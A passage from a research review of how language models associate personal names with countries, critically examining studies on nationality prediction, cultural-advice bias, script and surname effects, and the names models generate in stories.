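If k countries share all their names, the average is 1 − 1/k, which is 86% for seven countries, the number that share Maria. A high average therefore shows that countries share names and that the model has learned this, but not that one country dominates. To find that out, we have to look at which countries receive the guesses.

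For the same reason, comparing the flattening rates of Canada and Italy is misleading. Most of Canada's popular names are also popular in the United States or Britain, so a model can often link them to one of those countries instead. Many popular Italian names are rare elsewhere. Even a model with no preference among countries would have a much higher flattening rate for Canada than for Italy.

A low flattening rate can also hide a failure, because a name doesn't add to a country's rate if the model never lists that country for it. Amanda, Linda and Michelle, for example, are all popular in South Africa. A model that listed only the United States for these names would give South Africa a lower flattening rate than a model that listed both countries but picked the United States. South Africa's rate may be 22.5% because models usually guessed the country correctly, or because they often left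 it out. A fuller account would give, for each country, the share of names for which the model picks it as the single guess, the share for which the model lists it but picks another country, and the share for which the model doesn't list it.

### Which countries receive the guesses

In the English group, Pawar and colleagues count 24 cases in which a model recognised a name as possibly Canadian but guessed the United States, and 24 such cases for British names. In the Spanish group, models assigned 16 names from Mexico and 12 from Peru to Spain.

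We would expect similar guesses for Canadian names even from a well-informed model. The United States has more than eight times as many people as Canada, so if a name is about equally popular in both, the best single guess is the United States. A model that always made the best guess would give Canada a flattening rate close to 100% for the names the two countries share.

Mexico has more than twice as many people as Spain, so if a name is about equally popular in both countries, Mexico is the better guess. Population therefore doesn't explain why 16 Mexican names were assigned to Spain, which makes them better evidence of a skew than Canada's 92.5%, even though the researchers give Canada more attention. Some of the 16 may be much more popular in Spain, so being sure would require counts of each name in both countries.

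The number of names per country is also unclear. All the rates the researchers quote are multiples of 2.5%, or one name in 40, but with 30 names per country a single model's rates would be multiples of 3.3%. The American list of male names also seems too long. The ten on PyPI and seven others with an American figure in the study's table make at least 17, when there should be only 15. Both discrepancies would make sense if the researchers had used 40 names per country, 20 of each sex. But 55% of 40 British names is 22, fewer than the 24 reportedly assigned to the United States.

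Combining the answers of several models might explain all of these numbers, but Pawar and colleagues don't describe how they combined the answers. The contrast between Canada and Italy is too large to depend on the method, but smaller differences, such as Italy's 20% versus India's 22.5%, mean very little.

### When the guess and the advice disagree

The advice for Spanish names leaned towards Mexico, but the single guess for many Mexican names was Spain. A model can thus link the same name to different countries when users ask different questions, so whether it appears to stereotype the name Juan depends on the test.

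Across all the shared names, though, the guess and the advice matched 72.53% of the time. Pawar and colleagues counted a match when a model's guess was the country its advice leaned towards most often. The two were unrelated for 23.09% of the names, and the remaining 4% or so presumably fell in between.

The guess and the advice matched more often when the advice was strongly biased. For names where the two matched, about 9% of the replies were biased, compared with 3.2% for names where they didn't.

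The comparison is unreliable when few replies lean toward any country. If 3.2% of a name's 344 replies do, that is 11 replies, and three or four of them may be enough to put one country on top. Another set of replies could easily put a different country there. Some of the 23% are therefore likely due to chance rather than a real disagreement between the country a model guesses and the one its advice leans toward. The researchers could have estimated how many by generating the replies again and checking how often the top country changed.

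These averages also conflict with the 4% that the researchers report for shared names overall. If 72.53% of the names average 9% and another 23.09% average 3.2%, the overall average must be at least 7%. The researchers probably calculated the two sets of figures differently, which is another reason not to rely on the comparison between 4% for shared names and 7% for the rest.

Even so, a match for nearly three-quarters of the names is far more than chance would produce with 30 countries to choose from. Asking for a direct guess takes much less work than collecting dozens of replies about dinner and weddings, and for names with a strong lean toward one country, the guess is a good indication of which country the advice will favor. For names like James, where the advice mostly favors no country, the guess is a better guide to how the model would answer a quiz question than to how it would treat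 the user.

### Tests on newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of these tests on models released in 2026. The closest newer work is *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026). The researchers wrote conversations with clues to the user's country, such as personal names, local shops and phone numbers. They then showed the model a picture, for example of a thermometer, and asked for the temperature. A model that adapts to the user should answer in Fahrenheit for an American and in Celsius for someone from France. Because the right unit is a matter of fact, they could check the answers automatically, without a judge model.

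The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, several versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, and an older Llama model. With one clue, the best model in each family named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two clues it was almost always right. The models' choice of units improved much more slowly as clues were added. When the researchers told the models to work out the user's country before answering, the larger ones chose the right units about as often as they named the right country.

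Pawar and colleagues also found that models often named a country without adapting their advice to it, so this gap between guessing and advising seems to persist in newer models. But Miao and colleagues chose clues that point to one country. Flipkart, an Indian shopping site, is better evidence that a user is in India than the name Maria is that a user is in Mexico. Their study's ten countries also exclude Canada, Mexico and Spain.

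The only possible evidence about shared clues comes from Brazil. The researchers also asked vaguer questions, such as whether a picture showed afternoon or evening. Of all the countries, Gemini's answers changed most often for Brazil when the conversation contained clues, but least often when the user said which country they were from. Miao and colleagues suggest that Brazil may share some clues with other Latin American countries, which could have confused the model.

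They also tested what the models default to without any clues. When asked for the user's country, the models mostly answered "unknown", but their most common guess was the United States. The largest Qwen model chose it 94% of the time. For measurements, however, the models chose metric units more often, which most Americans don't use in daily life, and for prices they nearly always chose dollars. So a model can default to the United States for one kind of question and not for another. This may partly explain why the default bias in advice about food and clothing was so spread out, with Türkiye and Italy near the top.

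*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested cultural clues in a user's earlier conversations, not names. It gave each of 60 invented users, from six cultures including Afghan, Chinese and Maori, a history of 18 conversations that hinted at which customs the user followed. The models then answered health questions. GPT-5.2 accommodated the user's customs only 6.5% of the time with the history, compared with 3.5% without it. Even when the prompt stated the customs outright, the figure was 22.2%.

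GPT-5.2 also scored the replies, and it agreed with each of two human annotators on only 62% to 64% of the replies they checked, so the exact percentages are uncertain. If they are roughly right, a recent model can have plenty of evidence about a user's culture and still give much the same advice it would give anyone else. A first name alone is therefore less likely to have a large effect on its health advice. Questions about food and clothing may be different. The researchers had also removed direct statements of nationality from the conversation histories, so their results can't show whether GPT-5.2 would still treat James as an American.

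## Which countries are mistaken for which in nationality prediction

Nationality prediction tests which country a model links to a name more directly than advice about food or clothing does. Researchers give the model a person's full name, ask for a nationality, and compare the answer with the one on record. They score each answer as right or wrong, so they can test thousands of names and count how often the model mistakes one country's people for another's.

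### A test with 99 nationalities

Inoshita tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on 7,534 names from Park's collection of people with pages on the English Wikipedia. The prompt listed 99 nationalities, and the model had to return the five most likely in order. Its first answer was right for 75.9% of the names. Accuracy rose to 77.6% when Inoshita also told the model to criticise and correct its own answer.

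For comparison, Inoshita trained six classifiers on about 60,000 other names from the same collection. The best one was right 48.1% of the time. It uses strings of one to four letters, so it can learn, for example, that names ending in "-ez" often come from Spanish-speaking countries. The language model did far better without training for the task, using only what it had already learned from text.

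Most of the more elaborate prompts lowered the model's accuracy. It fell to 61.9% when the model had to choose a continent, then a region, then a nationality, probably because the model couldn't recover from a wrong first choice. A majority vote over five answers was right 76.3% of the time, hardly better than a single answer. Voting mostly removes errors that vary between attempts, so the model must make most of its errors consistently.

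The model's five answers included the right nationality for 87.7% of the names. In about half of the cases where its first answer was wrong, the right nationality was further down the list, which resembles the flattening that Pawar and colleagues measured. In the other half, the model either didn't connect the name with the right country at all or ranked at least five others above it.

### The commonest errors

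Inoshita lists the ten most common errors from one run with the plain prompt. Three of them are barely errors. The model called 67 English and 46 Welsh people British, and 60 Tamils Indian, but English and Welsh people are British, and most Tamils live in India.

The overlap comes from how Park assigned the labels. A program read the categories at the bottom of each person's Wikipedia page and chose the nationality word that occurred most often. A page in several categories for English footballers gets the label "English", while a page mostly in categories for British scientists gets "British". Counting these 173 answers as right raises the model's accuracy in that run from 75.7% to 78.0%.

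The table shows the other seven errors. Inoshita limits each nationality to between 500 and 800 names and keeps a tenth for testing, so each nationality has 50 to 80 test names. Those in the table all have 80. The last column compares the number of people with each label in Park's collection.

| Correct label | Model's answer | Names | Share of the 80 test names | People in the collection, answer to correct label |
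|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguayan | Argentine | 29 | 36% | 4 to 1 |
| Belarusian | Russian | 25 | 31% | 9 to 1 |
| Cuban | Mexican | 24 | 30% | 4 to 1 |
| Jamaican | American | 24 | 30% | 170 to 1 |
| Australian | American | 22 | 28% | 6 to 1 |
| Paraguayan | Argentine | 22 | 28% | 9 to 1 |
| Taiwanese | Chinese | 22 | 28% | 5 to 1 |

These shares are large, with more than a third of the Uruguayans classified as Argentine. But with only 80 names per country, a difference of a few names between rows means little. The ten most common errors make up only 341 of the 1,831 wrong answers, so most errors are spread over many other pairs of countries that Inoshita doesn't list.

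*Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026), a follow-up, gives the same kind of list for the self-checking prompt. Uruguayans, Paraguayans and Taiwanese no longer appear in the top ten. In their place are 22 Canadians and 21 Welsh people labeled American, and 20 Cypriots labeled Greek. The model also labeled 50 Australians and Jamaicans American, compared with 46 under the plain prompt. Self-checking improved accuracy overall but didn't make the model less likely to answer "American" for people from these two countries.

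### When the larger country is the best guess

In every row of the table, the model chose the country with at least six times as many people and more Wikipedia biographies. Since the two go together here, we can't tell from these errors which of them matters.

As with Canada and the United States, the larger country is often the best guess in everyday life. Argentina has about 13 times as many people as Uruguay, so "Argentine" is the best answer for a name equally common in both. In Inoshita's test, which has 80 names from each country, that answer would be wrong half the time. A request for the most likely nationality doesn't indicate that the test includes as many Uruguayans as Argentines.

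The language model answered "American" for Jordan Williams, a name labelled Welsh. Both parts of the name are common in the United States, which has about a hundred times as many people as Wales, so this was a sensible answer outside the test. XLM-RoBERTa, one of the trained classifiers, answered "Welsh". Its training data had equal numbers of Welsh and American names, and Williams is a more typical surname in Wales.

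Francis Zé, labelled Cameroonian, is a clearer mistake. The model predicted "French", but Zé is a Cameroonian surname and is rare in France, even though France has more than twice as many people as Cameroon. XLM-RoBERTa got this name right too, so the spelling may have been enough to identify the country. Inoshita suggests that the language model linked the name to the French language but did not account for the French-speaking countries of Africa.

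Santokh Singh Matharu, a Kenyan, was predicted to be Indian. The name is Indian in origin, but Kenya has had an Indian minority for generations, so such a name is not enough to determine whether someone grew up in India or Kenya.

A trained classifier can mistake one nationality for another more often than the reverse, even when both countries have the same number of training names. XLM-RoBERTa mistook 20 Austrians for Germans and 20 Germans for Austrians, as we'd expect from a classifier with no bias toward either country. But it also called 20 Peruvians and 19 Ecuadorians Mexican, and neither reverse error is among its ten most common. The limit of 800 names per country left Mexico, Peru and Ecuador with 640 training names each, so Inoshita can't be right to attribute these errors to the large number of Mexican names in the training data. XLM-RoBERTa may have become biased toward Mexico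 earlier, when its developers trained it on text in about a hundred languages. It may also have learned to label any Spanish name as Mexican if it couldn't link the name to a particular country.

The same limit undermines Inoshita's comparison of nationalities by how many names they had. Inoshita sorted the nationalities into three groups of 33, and GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 79.4% in the top group to 74.7% in the middle and 72.5% at the bottom. By Park's counts, 80 of the 99 nationalities reached the limit, including all 66 in the top and middle groups. Most of the drop is between these two groups, which had the same number of names per country, so the number of names can't explain it.

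### How near the near misses are

Inoshita argues that the language model's errors tend to be near misses, in which it gets the nationality wrong but the part of the world right. The evidence is a division of the 99 nationalities into 14 regions. According to the paper, the model named the right region in 86.2% of the cases where its nationality was wrong. But that figure includes all the names whose nationality it got right. The counts in the paper give a much lower number:

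| | GPT-4.1-mini | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Right nationality | 5,703 | 3,292 |
| Wrong nationality, right region | 788 | 1,743 |
| Wrong nationality, wrong region | 1,043 | 2,499 |
| Share of wrong answers in the right region | 43% | 41% |

When the language model and the trained classifier predict the wrong nationality, both choose one from the right region much more often than the roughly 9% expected by chance. The language model's wrong answers are hardly any closer than the classifier's, but it is wrong less than half as often.

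Even the language model's 43% share depends on the overlapping labels, falling to 37% without the English, Welsh and Tamil answers. XLM-RoBERTa made each of those three errors at most 19 times, so its share would stay above 40%. By this measure, the trained classifier comes slightly closer.

Ming and colleagues got a similar result with a newer model, GPT-5. They gave it about 4,000 names of academics, up to 50 from each of 99 countries, and it predicted the right country for 58.6%. When they merged the countries into 39 groups, accuracy rose to 75.3%, and with 12 groups it rose to 79.1%. They conclude that the low score mainly reflects confusion among closely related countries, such as Russia and Ukraine, which share the name Andrey Ivanov. But only about 40% of the wrong answers counted as right with 39 groups, and about half with 12. The other half placed the name in the wrong broad part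 of the world.

Regions are a rough measure of how close two countries are. Inoshita puts Cuba and Mexico in different regions, so mistaking a Cuban for a Mexican counts as a distant error, while mistaking a Belarusian for a Russian counts as a near one. The model may also assign countries to different regions than Inoshita does. When Inoshita prompted it for the region directly, it was right only 71.5% of the time, although the nationalities it predicted fell in the right region 86.2% of the time. A model that can identify someone as Egyptian can presumably locate Egypt, but it may not put Egypt in the same region as the researcher, who could count it as either Africa or the Middle East.

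### Hispanic names and wrong labels

These tests give each name one correct nationality, even if people in several countries share the name. José Manuel Hernández has the label "Guatemalan", so the model's answer, "Mexican", counts as wrong, although there must be many Mexicans with that name. Inoshita acknowledges the problem and suggests that future tests accept several answers or score the probability a model gives each country.

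The problem is especially serious for Spanish names, which a whole continent shares. *Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models* (AlNuaimi, Marti and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models on Park's full test set of about 111,000 names. It kept Wikipedia's proportions, in which 27% of the people are American. The best model, GPT-4o, was right for 76% of the names.

In another version of the test, the models also had to guess each person's race, birth date and country of origin. GPT-4o named the right nationality for 85% of the people it labeled Asian or Pacific Islander, 82% of those it labeled black and 75% of those it labeled white, but only 56% of those it labeled Hispanic. None of the other 11 models got above 50% for Hispanic names, and the weakest got 18%.

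AlNuaimi and colleagues attribute the low scores to confusion between Latin Americans and people with the label "American". They say migration and the large Latin American communities in the United States make it hard to tell a Mexican from a Mexican American by name. This is a good reason to expect uncertain predictions, but they don't report how often the model predicted each country, so we can't tell whether it more often labeled Latin Americans as Americans or the reverse.

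Some apparent confusions between countries come from wrong labels in the test data. AlNuaimi and colleagues found a Brazilian hurdler, a Panamanian athlete, a Cuban cyclist and a Venezuelan sprinter whom Park's collection lists as American. The models had named the right country for all four, but these answers were counted as errors. The labels are probably wrong because of the Pan American Games. A successful athlete's page may mention the Games in several categories, and a program that counts nationality words would count "American" each time.

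Other labels probably have similar faults. In Inoshita's follow-up, one prompt asked the model to recall famous people with the same name before answering, and the model then classified 13 of about 58 Guineans as Australian. Some of these people may be from Papua New Guinea, Australia's neighbour, rather than Guinea in West Africa, since "Papua New Guinean" also contains the word "Guinean". That would make the confusion with Australia easier to explain.

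Nobody has reported how many of the labels are wrong, so we can't tell how many of the errors on Hispanic names come from the models and how many from the test's labels. The "American" mistake should affect Inoshita's results less, because only 80 of the test names have that label, compared with more than a quarter of the names in the full collection.

### Recognising the person instead of the name

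Ye and colleagues complained in 2017 that nationality classifiers relied on small, unrepresentative lists of names, typically from Wikipedia. For language models, the bigger concern is that they are also trained on Wikipedia, so a model may give the right nationality because its training data included text about that person. Its score then overstates how well it can predict nationality from an unfamiliar person's name.

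AlNuaimi and colleagues found clear cases of models remembering particular people. For Sho Yano, an American with a Japanese name, a model gave the right nationality and the exact birth date, which nobody can work out from a name. They think such memory plays a limited role, because the models named a nationality different from the person's country of origin in only 0.8% of cases. But that figure can only reveal memory of people like Yano, whose nationality and origin differ. A model will answer "German" for Angela Merkel whether it remembers her or only recognises a German name.

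Matharu, the Kenyan with an Indian name, is probably another case. When Inoshita prompted GPT-4.1-mini to recall real people first, it predicted "Kenyan". Nothing in the name suggests Kenya, so the prediction most likely came from memorized information about him.

A conventional classifier can be much more accurate on names that were used to build it. Park trained one on most of a collection of Wikipedia names, and it was right for 55.1% of the rest. The published version was built with the whole collection and reports complete certainty for any name that occurs in Wikipedia. When Ming and colleagues tested it, it was right for 95.8% of Wikipedia names and 46.7% of academics' names.

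Language models also do much worse on academics, most of whom have no Wikipedia page. GPT-4o was right for 76% of the Wikipedia names in AlNuaimi's test but 54.4% of the academics in the test by Ming and colleagues. GPT-5 was right for 58.6% of academics, while GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, was right for 75.9% of Wikipedia names. We would expect gaps like these if models recognised many of the people on Wikipedia.

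The tests differ in other ways too. Wikipedia covers many Americans, so a model that often answers "American" will often be right, which may have raised GPT-4o's score in AlNuaimi's test. Some academics publish under initials, which removes most of the evidence in a first name. Academics are also labelled by where they work rather than by nationality.

Bad labels alone probably don't explain GPT-5's lower score, though. Even if all of GPT-5's correct answers were among the 84% of labels that GPT-4o rated plausible, it would have matched only about 70% of those labels. Part of the difference between 58.6% and 75.9% may well come from recognising people, but these tests don't measure how much. Researchers could measure it by testing one model on famous and unknown people from the same countries, using self-reported nationalities.

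The results for academics are the better guide to how models predict the nationality of ordinary users. Few chatbot users appear in an encyclopaedia, and a model with no information about a person can only use the name.

### Names that a model invents

A model could also favour some countries when it produces names. Ming and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's wrong answers favour names from particular groups, for example whether it gives an English name when the correct one is Japanese. They used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that language models often get wrong. The answer to 1,041 of the questions is a person's name, and GPT-4o got 33.6% of these right.

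The researchers used their own classifier to sort the correct names and GPT-4o's invented ones into 12 broad groups. The proportions were similar in both sets, so they found no strong demographic shift. They were more concerned that GPT-4o's accuracy varied considerably between groups.

The result is evidence against a crude preference for English names, but it provides little information about shared names. With only twelve groups, the comparison can't detect an American name given in place of a Canadian one, or a Mexican name in place of a Peruvian one. Comparing totals can also hide errors that cancel out. If GPT-4o replaced ten Japanese names with English ones and ten English names with Japanese ones, the proportions wouldn't change. The questions also often mention a place, a prize or an institution, which helps the model invent a name that fits.

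### The results by region

The studies agree most about English names. Pawar and colleagues found that models often assigned Canadian and British first names to the United States, and Inoshita found the same for the full names of Australians and Jamaicans.

The two studies differ on Spanish-language names. In the single guesses that Pawar and colleagues collected, names from Mexico and Peru were mistaken for Spanish ones. In Inoshita's test, Cuban names were mistaken for Mexican ones, and Uruguayan and Paraguayan names for Argentine ones. No names were mistaken for Spanish ones in that test because Park's collection has no label for Spain, so "Spanish" wasn't among the 99 nationalities the model could choose. If it had been, the model might have labeled some of the Cuban and Uruguayan names Spanish instead. The collection also has no labels for Poland, Scotland or South Africa.

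These studies provide little evidence about African countries. Inoshita's test includes 15 African nationalities, but none appears among GPT-4.1-mini's ten most common errors, so only a few individual names show which countries the model mistakes them for. The model labeled Francis Zé as French, and it did the same with Riad Hammadou, an Algerian, when Inoshita had it recall famous people first. The labels that Ming and colleagues used are also weakest for African countries.

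In the table, "gains" means a model chose the country for people or names from the countries in the next column. For the first names Jun, Ali and Mohammed, it means the model's advice most often leaned towards that country.

| Region | Country that gains | Countries that lose | Study | Agreement and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | United States | Australia, Jamaica, Canada, Wales | Inoshita, both prompts | Agrees with the next row |
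| English-speaking countries | United States | Canada, United Kingdom | Pawar and colleagues | Agrees with the row above |
| Spanish-speaking America | Argentina | Uruguay, Paraguay | Inoshita | "Spanish" not available as an answer |
| Spanish-speaking America | Mexico | Cuba | Inoshita | "Spanish" not available as an answer |
| Spanish-speaking America | Spain | Mexico, Peru | Pawar and colleagues | Conflicts with the two rows above |
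| Latin America and the United States | Unclear | Unclear | AlNuaimi and colleagues | Frequent confusion, some wrong labels |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | Belarus | Inoshita | One study |
| Eastern Mediterranean | Greece | Cyprus | Inoshita, self-checking prompt | One study |
| East Asia | China | Taiwan | Inoshita | One study |
| East Asia | Japan, for Jun | China, Philippines | Pawar and colleagues | One first name |
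| Middle East and North Africa | Türkiye, for Ali | Iran, Morocco, Egypt | Pawar and colleagues | Thin: one first name |
| Middle East and North Africa | Morocco, for Mohammed | Egypt | Pawar and colleagues | Thin: one first name |
| South Asia | India | None, apart from the overlapping label "Tamil" | Inoshita | Thin |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | France | Cameroon | Inoshita | Very thin: one person's name |

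## How language, script and full names change the result

Most tests of what language models do with names, including those by Pawar and colleagues and by Inoshita, use English prompts and names in Latin letters. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, point out that research on bias in language models has the same gap more generally. But many people write to chatbots in Arabic, Thai or Chinese, and many give a surname as well as a first name. Either can change the model's evidence about the person's country.

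### Names that merge or split in Latin letters

Romanisation, or writing a name in Latin letters, can merge names that differ in their own script. Pawar and colleagues found that advice for Jun leaned towards Japan about twice as often as towards China. A Chinese man named Jun may write his name 军 ("army"), a simplified character used in mainland China but not in Japan. A Japanese man named Jun may write 純 ("pure"), which Mandarin speakers pronounce "chun". In the Philippines, Jun is often short for Junior and has no Chinese character. A model could tell these three men apart if they typed their names as they write them at home, but it has much less information if they all type "Jun".

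Romanisation can also distinguish people whose names are written with the same characters. The surname 林 usually becomes Lin in Beijing, Lam in Hong Kong, Lim in Singapore and Hayashi in Japan. Its Latin spelling is therefore better evidence of the country than the character is.

The Arabic name Muhammad also has several written forms. Its Latin spellings include Mohammed and Mohamed, both common in North Africa, while the Turkish form is Mehmet and a common West African form is Mamadou. An Arabic speaker may recognise all four as versions of one name, but a language model receives four different strings, each of which appeared near different words in its training text.

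Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users with this name in Egypt and 1,000 in Morocco. Suppose also that 80% of the Egyptians and 40% of the Moroccans spell it Mohamed, and the rest spell it Mohammed. These numbers are invented, but they show how much a spelling can matter:

| What the user types | Users in Egypt | Users in Morocco | Probability of Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name in Arabic letters | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
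| Mohamed | 800 | 400 | 67% |
| Mohammed | 200 | 600 | 25% |

Adding an "m" to Mohamed changes the best guess from Egypt to Morocco. Pawar and colleagues found that advice for Mohammed leaned towards Morocco more often than Egypt, but this may not hold for Mohamed. Writing the name in Arabic script adds Iran and Pakistan to the possible countries, because Persian and Urdu speakers write it with the same letters as Arabic speakers.

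Spelling is still imperfect evidence of where a person is from. It often reflects the habits of whichever official first wrote the name in Latin letters, and families keep a spelling when they move, so a Mehmet may well have grown up in Berlin, or a Mamadou in Paris.

### The same names in English, Chinese and Thai

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo tested whether models judge people differently when their names appear in another script. They chose 100 first names and 50 surnames for each of nine groups: Chinese, Indian, Iranian, Jewish, Russian, Thai, White American, Black American and Hispanic. They paired every first name with every surname in the same group, which gave 5,000 full names per group and 45,000 in total.

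The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to predict each person's score in a maths competition and rate the person's authenticity, from the name alone. They used five combinations of language and script: English prompts with Latin letters, and Chinese and Thai prompts with either Latin letters or the local script. With two models and two questions, there were 20 conditions. The researchers collected one reply per name in each condition, for a total of 900,000 replies.

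For each condition, they ranked the nine groups by score. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

DeepSeek's maths rankings hardly changed. Every pair of rankings had a correlation of at least 0.90, with Chinese names always first and Russian names second. GPT-4o-mini's maths rankings depended on the script. The three rankings with Latin letters had an average correlation of 0.94 with each other, and the two with local scripts had a correlation of 0.97. The average correlation between Latin-letter and local-script rankings was only 0.66.

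The table shows some of the changes:

| Model and question | Group | Prompt | Rank in Latin letters | Rank in local script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, maths | Chinese | Thai | 1st | 6th |
| GPT-4o-mini, maths | White | Chinese and Thai | 3rd | 1st |
| DeepSeek-V3, maths | Chinese | Chinese and Thai | 1st | 1st |
| DeepSeek-V3, authenticity | Thai | Thai | 5th | 1st |

The prompt's language stays the same in each row, so any difference must come from the change of script. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo call this "script-gated bias". They also describe some of the rankings as inversely correlated, but that is too strong for the maths results as a whole, where an average correlation of 0.66 means the rankings are still fairly similar. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences, because when scores are close, a group can drop several places by losing a point or two.

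GPT-4o-mini's rankings for Chinese and Thai script were nearly identical, which would be unlikely if it failed to recognise many names in an unfamiliar script and scored them more or less at random. The researchers suggest that the script acts as context, because models learn to associate each script with particular cultures. Frequency may also matter, because Chinese and Thai writers mention some foreign names far more often than others, so a model may know the Thai spelling of an American name better than that of an Iranian one.

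The researchers didn't ask either model to name a country, and they excluded names of ambiguous origin, so the study included no shared names. Its results still make it risky to assume that findings for Maria or Ali in Latin letters also hold in Thai or Arabic script. If a change of script can move a group from first to sixth in predicted maths ability, it could plausibly also change which country a model links to a name. Testing this would require little more than translating the prompts that Pawar and colleagues used and writing the names in the local script.

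### What a surname adds

A surname can remove much of the uncertainty about a shared first name. In the earlier example, the invented first name belongs to 600,000 people in country A, 400,000 in B and 200,000 in C. Suppose the person also has a surname that 1% of people have in B but only 0.1% in A and C. If the first name is as common among people with this surname as among everyone else in their country, 600 people in A, 4,000 in B and 200 in C have the full name. The probability that the person is from B rises from 33% to 83%.

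That assumption often fails. A family named Wang in the United States is more likely than its neighbours to choose a Chinese first name. Multiplying the American shares of a first name and a surname therefore overestimates the number of people called Sam Wang and underestimates the number of Wangs with a Chinese first name.

Mixed names like Sam Wang are hard to place, even for someone familiar with both the first name and the surname. Sam Wang could be from Ohio or Hong Kong, or he could be from Shanghai and use "Sam" only with foreigners. A model that links him to China because of his surname, or to the United States because of his first name, leaves out the other possibilities.

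*Name of Thrones* (Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, 2025), an earlier study by the same two researchers, tested 20,000 mixed names, made by combining 100 White American first names with 50 Chinese, 50 Indian, 50 Thai and 50 Hispanic surnames. It also tested 25,000 names in which the first name and surname came from the same group. Among other questions, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to predict how a student with each name would score in school maths and in the AMC 10, an American maths competition.

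The table gives the average predictions for male names:

| Surname | School maths, first name from the same group | School maths, White first name | Competition, first name from the same group | Competition, White first name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1 | 84.0 | 131.3 | 131.5 |
| Indian | 83.2 | 81.7 | 127.1 | 124.6 |
| Thai | 80.8 | 81.1 | 121.8 | 122.2 |
| Hispanic | 80.8 | 80.9 | 122.2 | 121.5 |
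| White | 81.2 | 81.2 | 122.8 | 122.8 |

The same White first names were paired with surnames from each group, so differences between those pairings come from the surnames. Replacing a White surname with a Chinese one raised the predicted competition score by 8.7 points, and replacing the first name with a Chinese one as well made almost no difference. For Indian names, the surname added 1.8 points and the first name another 2.5.

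The researchers conclude that a Western first name helps Chinese girls and Thai students of both sexes, but the gains in school maths are small, at 0.3 points for Chinese girls and Thai boys and 1.8 for Thai girls. Predictions for the same groups differ by much more between sets of results in the paper. White boys have an average competition score of 133.9 in one set and 122.8 in another, and the researchers don't explain why. In the set with the higher figure, Chinese boys are only 1.7 points ahead of White boys. The size of the surname effect is therefore uncertain, and the smaller effects of first names may not be real.

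Results from Meta's Llama 3.2 give some support to the idea that surnames matter. The model refused most of the questions but did predict competition scores. Boys with fully Thai or Hispanic names had lower predicted scores than boys with fully White names, and most of the gap remained when only the surname was Thai or Hispanic. For Thai surnames, the gap was 10.2 points with a Thai first name and 7.1 with a White one. For Hispanic surnames, it was 6.0 points with a Hispanic first name and 5.4 with a White one.

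Predicted maths scores are only indirect evidence of how models guess countries. Still, we would expect a model that reacts so strongly to a surname to also use it when guessing a country, so the results for first names alone probably overstate how often a model would link someone who gives a full name to the wrong country. Pawar and colleagues tested only first names and Inoshita tested only full names, so we can't tell from either study how much a surname helps.

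Surnames can be shared too. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo left Black Americans out of the 2025 study because many have surnames of European origin that look the same as those of White Americans. Lee is an English surname as well as a common spelling of a Chinese and a Korean one. The surname Williams barely helps distinguish an American James Williams from a British, Canadian or Jamaican one.

### Names that models choose for a given country

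Researchers can also reverse the test by giving the model a country and recording which names it outputs. This measures P(name | country) instead of P(country | name).

Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025), in *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models*, had five small vision-language models write children's stories in English. Each prompt included a picture, a topic and a nationality. The researchers collected 73,500 stories and calculated the most characteristic words for each nationality, meaning words that are frequent in some stories but absent from most.

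In the stories by Qwen2.5-VL 7B, one of the five models, Lily is among the ten most characteristic words for American, British, Canadian and Chinese children, and Jack is among them for all but the Chinese children. The model thus correctly links each name to several countries. Lily could be a Chinese girl's Western name, though it may seem out of place on the Chinese list next to Xiaoming and Mei. Other choices look more like mistakes. Two of the models often named Nigerian children Kofi, and Qwen used Akwasi, but both names come from the Akan people, who live mainly in Ghana and Ivory Coast.

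Canadian stories depend less on names. Canada shares so many names with other countries that a story needs other details to be recognisably Canadian. In Gemma 3 12B's Canadian stories, only two of the ten most characteristic words are first names, Elsie and Liam. The others include maple, hockey, moose and syrup.

For other countries, names provide many of the clues to nationality. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026), researchers had five models write children's stories for 193 nationalities on 125 topics. They trained a classifier to recognise the nationality, then removed the words most closely associated with each one. For GPT-4o-mini's stories, the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.968 to the level of random guessing after they removed the top 11% of words. For the other models, the share ranged from 9% to 17%.

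The remaining text was often the same across stories. The phrase "there lived a young boy named" occurred in stories for all 193 nationalities, followed by Timmy for an American boy, Liwei for a Chinese boy, Julien for a French boy and Arjun for an Indian boy. The classifier's near-perfect performance doesn't show that each country had its own names, because it could also use places, foods and sports.

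Both studies probably undercount shared names, because they look for words that set one nationality's stories apart, and a name that a model gives to children from twenty countries doesn't do that. Lily must have been very common in Qwen's stories to appear on four lists.

A second problem is that models choose from a narrow range of names. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German, without specifying a country. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most frequent names in all four languages. In the French stories, 16.6% of the named characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of babies born in France in 2020. Only about half of the characters in the English stories had a first name that appears in American birth records.

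Names that Spanish speakers in many countries share were rare in the Spanish stories. Maria accounts for 12.3% of the names in Spain's register, Jose for 5.5% and Juan for 3.1%, but none of them was among the five most frequent names in the stories, even though the fifth accounted for only 3.1%. A researcher who counted names in these stories might wrongly conclude that the models barely associate Maria with Spanish. The models evidently do associate the two but use other names more often in fiction. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also removed accents before counting, so the French Léo and the Italian or German Leo were counted as one name.

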